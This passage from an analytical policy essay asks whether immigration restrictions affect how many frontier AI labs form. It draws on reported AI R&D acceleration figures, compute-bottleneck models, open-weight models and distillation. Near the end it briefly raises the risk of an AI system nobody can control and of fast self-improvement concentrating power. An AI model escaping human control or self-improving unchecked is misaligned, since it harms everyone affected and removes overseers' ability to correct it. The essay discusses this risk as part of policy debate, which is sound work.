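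A ban can also keep an existing lab going. If a foreign company hired away most of DeepSeek's senior staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection's, China could lose a frontier lab. Keeping those people in China would preserve the lab but wouldn't create a new one. If they stayed at DeepSeek rather than starting companies in Hangzhou, the ban might strengthen DeepSeek and lead to fewer spinouts.

Two governments can therefore judge the same rule in opposite ways. A government that wants more labs at home should worry about every founder who leaves. But if a government wants fewer labs in the world, it gains nothing by blocking a founder who then starts the same lab abroad, and it loses the power to regulate that lab.

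### What happens when AI does the research?

Labs could need fewer experienced people as AI takes over more of the work. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, concludes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR is very uncertain about both figures. The speed-up could plausibly be from 1.3 to 3 times, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models.

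Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by October the agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code to serve models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task a model completes half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months.

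Some of this work used to depend on tacit knowledge. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding office hours. Staff report that agents are now very good at fixing problems with the company's research systems. A new engineer would once have learned these fixes from colleagues and could have taken them to another company, whereas an agent that relies on OpenAI's private code and records stays at OpenAI.

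Small teams may soon be enough to start a frontier lab. A group that once needed seven specialists to resign together might need only two or three, and if one of them couldn't get a visa, the others could use AI agents to do that person's work. If, as a result, the number of teams doubled to 100 and the share needing a foreign-born founder halved to 30%, the same rule would prevent 4.5% of labs instead of 9%, and the yearly total would rise to 0.96.

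New labs can afford a lot of help from AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, and Udinmwen reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. At those rates, a team of 43 working 250 days a year would spend between $26 million and $247 million a year. Discovery Loop, with $1.2 billion, could pay the higher figure for several years if it had no other costs.

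But a new lab can't buy everything the leaders use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as noting that AI companies keep stronger models for internal use and run them with far more computing power than outsiders have. A new lab would be competing with the leaders while relying on the weaker models they rent out.

The other reading is that computing power will decide everything. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and agents that produce more ideas also create more experiments to run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress in AI software is proportional to

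*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is computing power for research. Suppose a new lab has as much labour as a leader but 3% of its computing power. It would progress about a fifth as fast, and would need roughly 18 times the leader's labour to keep up.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out a stricter version, in which extra labour helps less and less unless computing power also grows. Even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would then speed up progress about thirtyfold at most. If that limit is proportional to computing power, a lab with 3% of a leader's chips could never exceed about 90% of the leader's present pace, while the leader, with the same AI researchers, could reach 30 times its present pace.

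METR's findings don't settle which reading is right. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli argues that companies give researchers more computing power for experiments as they become more productive, and that accounting for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but that finding concerns one of the best-supplied labs in the world. Anthropic redacted METR's details on bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

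On both readings, the movement of most researchers matters less to the number of labs. The exception is the few people who decide which ideas are worth trying. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, and high-level planning is a tiny part of what its agents produce. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. If agents do most of the other work, each person with good judgement can direct far more of it, so losing that person would hurt a lab more than it does now.

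### Can open models and published methods replace hiring?

A lab that can't hire people who know how to build a strong model can sometimes download one instead. Epoch AI finds that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its tests of hacking ability, matches the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. A new lab could improve a model like that without paying to train one from scratch. It's debatable whether this would make it a frontier lab, since part of the model would be someone else's work.

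Published methods can also save a lot of computing power. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B does about as well on several tests as xAI's Grok 4, a model nearly 90 times its size, because the Allen Institute for AI carefully selected and cleaned its training data. These results don't show that it matches Grok 4 in general, but the institute publishes its data and code, so any team can try to improve on the model.

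Labs can also learn from closed models by training on their answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to do this. Denain and Wu looked for signs of copying in company accounts. A follower that learns from the leaders should need fewer experiments, so it should spend a larger share of its research computing on final training runs. As expected, MiniMax spent 22.6% on them and OpenAI 9.6%, but Z.ai spent only 12.3%. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its video models, so this evidence is weak.

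All these substitutes are better for catching up than for taking the lead. An open model reflects what its makers had learned by its release, but not what they plan to try next. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If so, some of the most useful knowledge is in neither the open models nor the published papers.

Li, the RSIS analyst quoted by ChinaTechNews, expects tacit knowledge to stop spreading as travel becomes harder. That would probably have little effect on the number of companies a few months behind the leaders, as long as other companies keep releasing good open models. The leading open models now come from China, so a Chinese government decision to stop their release could do more than a US visa rule to keep new labs from catching up.

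### How many labs should there be?

Supporters of open immigration, such as the Institute for Progress and the economists at the National Foundation for American Policy, mostly want the United States to have more and stronger AI companies. Foreign researchers start labs, staff existing ones and train their successors. The American lead in AI is also not large enough for the country to turn them away without risk. Stanford HAI counts 59 notable American models in 2025 and 35 Chinese ones, while China leads in AI papers, citations and patents.

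People who worry about AI safety raise the hardest objection for supporters of openness to immigration. More talent speeds up every American lab, which may push China to hurry too. If the main danger is an AI system that nobody can control, that system would harm Americans wherever it was built. Supporters can reply that a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. That reply works only if the country's labs would use the time, and they might not if several of them are racing one another.

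Supporters of restriction, including the senators behind the GATE Act, base their case on concerns about theft and coercion. That case doesn't depend on the number of labs, since helping an existing Chinese lab could do as much damage as helping to found a new one.

A ban on foreign researchers would protect a US lead over China of only months, and the United States would lose far more researchers than it would deny to China. A ban also wouldn't stop distillation, because companies can query American models from abroad, as MiniMax did with Claude.

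The third position is that there should be fewer frontier labs because racing makes each less careful. Someone who trusts Gan's model of racing labs might therefore welcome any rule that keeps a new lab from forming, including a visa rule.

The main argument against reducing the number of frontier labs is that each remaining lab would have more power. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* warns that if AI begins to improve itself quickly, economic and military power could become much more concentrated in a few companies or countries.

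Immigration rules are also a poor way to reach the goal. They leave the existing labs in place, and a would-be founder who can't leave an employer may spend the next five years improving that employer's models. On the illustrative numbers, the rules would take 22 years to prevent one new lab. Tadepalli thinks his results favour limits on computing power for research, which would affect existing labs as well as new ones. A government could combine such limits with open immigration and careful vetting of the few people who can copy a model's weights. A cap on each lab's computing power would slow the leaders most, while a costly licence to use large amounts of it would mainly keep out newcomers.
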